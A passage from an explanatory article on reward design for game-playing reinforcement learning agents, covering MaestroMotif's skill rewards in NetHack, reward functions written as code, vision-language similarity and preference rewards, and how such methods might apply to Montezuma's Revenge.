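Motif learns a single reward, which is a problem when a task has several parts. *MaestroMotif* (Klissarov, Henaff and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to five skills: exploring a level, going down, going up, trading with shopkeepers and using altars. The designers describe each skill in a sentence or two, and a language model's comparisons produce a separate reward for each. Another language model writes a program that determines when each skill may start, when it should stop and which comes next. For a new task, the model writes a new program, and the skills need no further training.

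The table shows success rates for reaching three places in the dungeon. The Motif agent trained on a reward learned for each task, and the agent in the last column trained on the task's true reward plus the score.

| Place | MaestroMotif | Motif | True reward and score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gnomish Mines | 46% | 9% | 3.2% |
| Delphi (the oracle's level) | 29% | 2% | 0% |
| Minetown | 7.2% | 0% | 0% |

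The researchers also set three longer tasks. In one, the agent had to move between the first three levels until it had at least 20 gold pieces and had defeated 25 monsters, and then try to quit the game. MaestroMotif succeeded in 24.8% of attempts at this task and 7% to 8% at the other two. Motif never succeeded at any of them.

These results don't isolate the effect of having several rewards. MaestroMotif's designers also divided the game into useful skills, and its programs can record which parts of a task the agent has completed. The language model also received more information, including the player's level in the dungeon and how the observation had changed over the last 100 steps.

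When the agent practised only one skill in each game, it failed to maximise the reward for most skills. It can't practise trading, for example, until it has found a shopkeeper, which requires exploring and using stairs. Practising all the skills in the same game let the agent use the easier ones to reach places where it could learn the harder ones.

### Rewards written as code

A language model can also write the reward function as a program instead of comparing events. Zheng and colleagues describe several such methods, including Eureka and Text2Reward. An agent trains on the program's reward, and the language model then revises the program using a summary of the results. These methods have worked well for simulated robots, but they require either the simulator's source code or a detailed description of the available variables. It is also unclear how such a program could handle images or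 free text.

Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues compared four ways of getting a reward from a language model: comparisons, direct scores, code, and similarity to a description of the goal. They tested each on NetHack, Wordle, web tasks and Meta-World's robot-arm tasks. Only comparisons worked in all four domains, and similarity did worst. On the robot tasks, code that GPT-4o wrote from images had a 0% success rate, which rose to 79% when the model also received an expert demonstration.

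One advantage of a program in Montezuma's Revenge is that it could track whether the explorer has a key. The usual reward network takes only four frames as input, so it can't do this unless the key is visible on the screen. But the program would first need the explorer's position and the contents of the room.

### Vision-language models as judges

A vision-language model takes both images and text as input, so it might judge a game that prints no messages. The simplest method converts the screen and a description of the goal into lists of numbers and uses their similarity as the reward:

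r = (L · I) / (‖L‖ ‖I‖),

where L represents the description and I the image. In Minecraft, MineCLIP computes such a reward with a model trained on many videos of people playing the game. *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling (2025)* notes that similarity rewards are often noisy and depend heavily on the wording of the task. *Preference VLM (2025)* plots the similarity during an expert's performance of a robot task and finds that it follows the expert's progress only in part. An explorer one jump away from the key may pose the same problem, because the picture hardly changes when he takes it.

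Other methods have the model compare two images and then learn a reward from its choices. In *VLM-AR3L*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) learn two rewards from such preferences. One rates each image by itself, and the other compares successive images to estimate whether the agent has moved towards or away from the goal. They report consistently better results than earlier methods that learn rewards from vision-language models. The second reward resembles potential-based shaping, since an agent that stands still makes no progress and should receive no reward from it. The first could still reward an explorer for staying on the top rung of a ladder.

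The model also has to interpret images correctly. In the comparison by Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues, a small vision-language model's preferences led to a success rate of only 15% on a task where a robot arm sweeps an object into a hole. Training the model on about 100 captioned images of the task improved the result significantly. A model that evaluates Atari screens might need similar training, since small, blocky sprites look very different from photographs.

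### What this would take in Atari

Motif, MaestroMotif and ONI all use NetHack, so their results don't show whether a language model's comparisons would help in Montezuma's Revenge. *Read and Reap the Rewards*, by Wu and colleagues, does concern Atari games, and its method uses a language model and a game's instruction manual to help define the reward.

Applying Motif to Montezuma's Revenge would require captions for events well before the first points. A caption for taking the key would come too late, because an agent that explores at random almost never gets that far. Captions for climbing down the first ladder, reaching the rope and passing the skull would give the agent earlier rewards to learn from. These rewards would resemble the checkpoints that Aytar and colleagues took from a video, which were enough for an agent to score well in this game. The language model would have to infer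 from its knowledge of the game which events lead to the key, and the captions would have to distinguish reaching the rope from falling just short of it.
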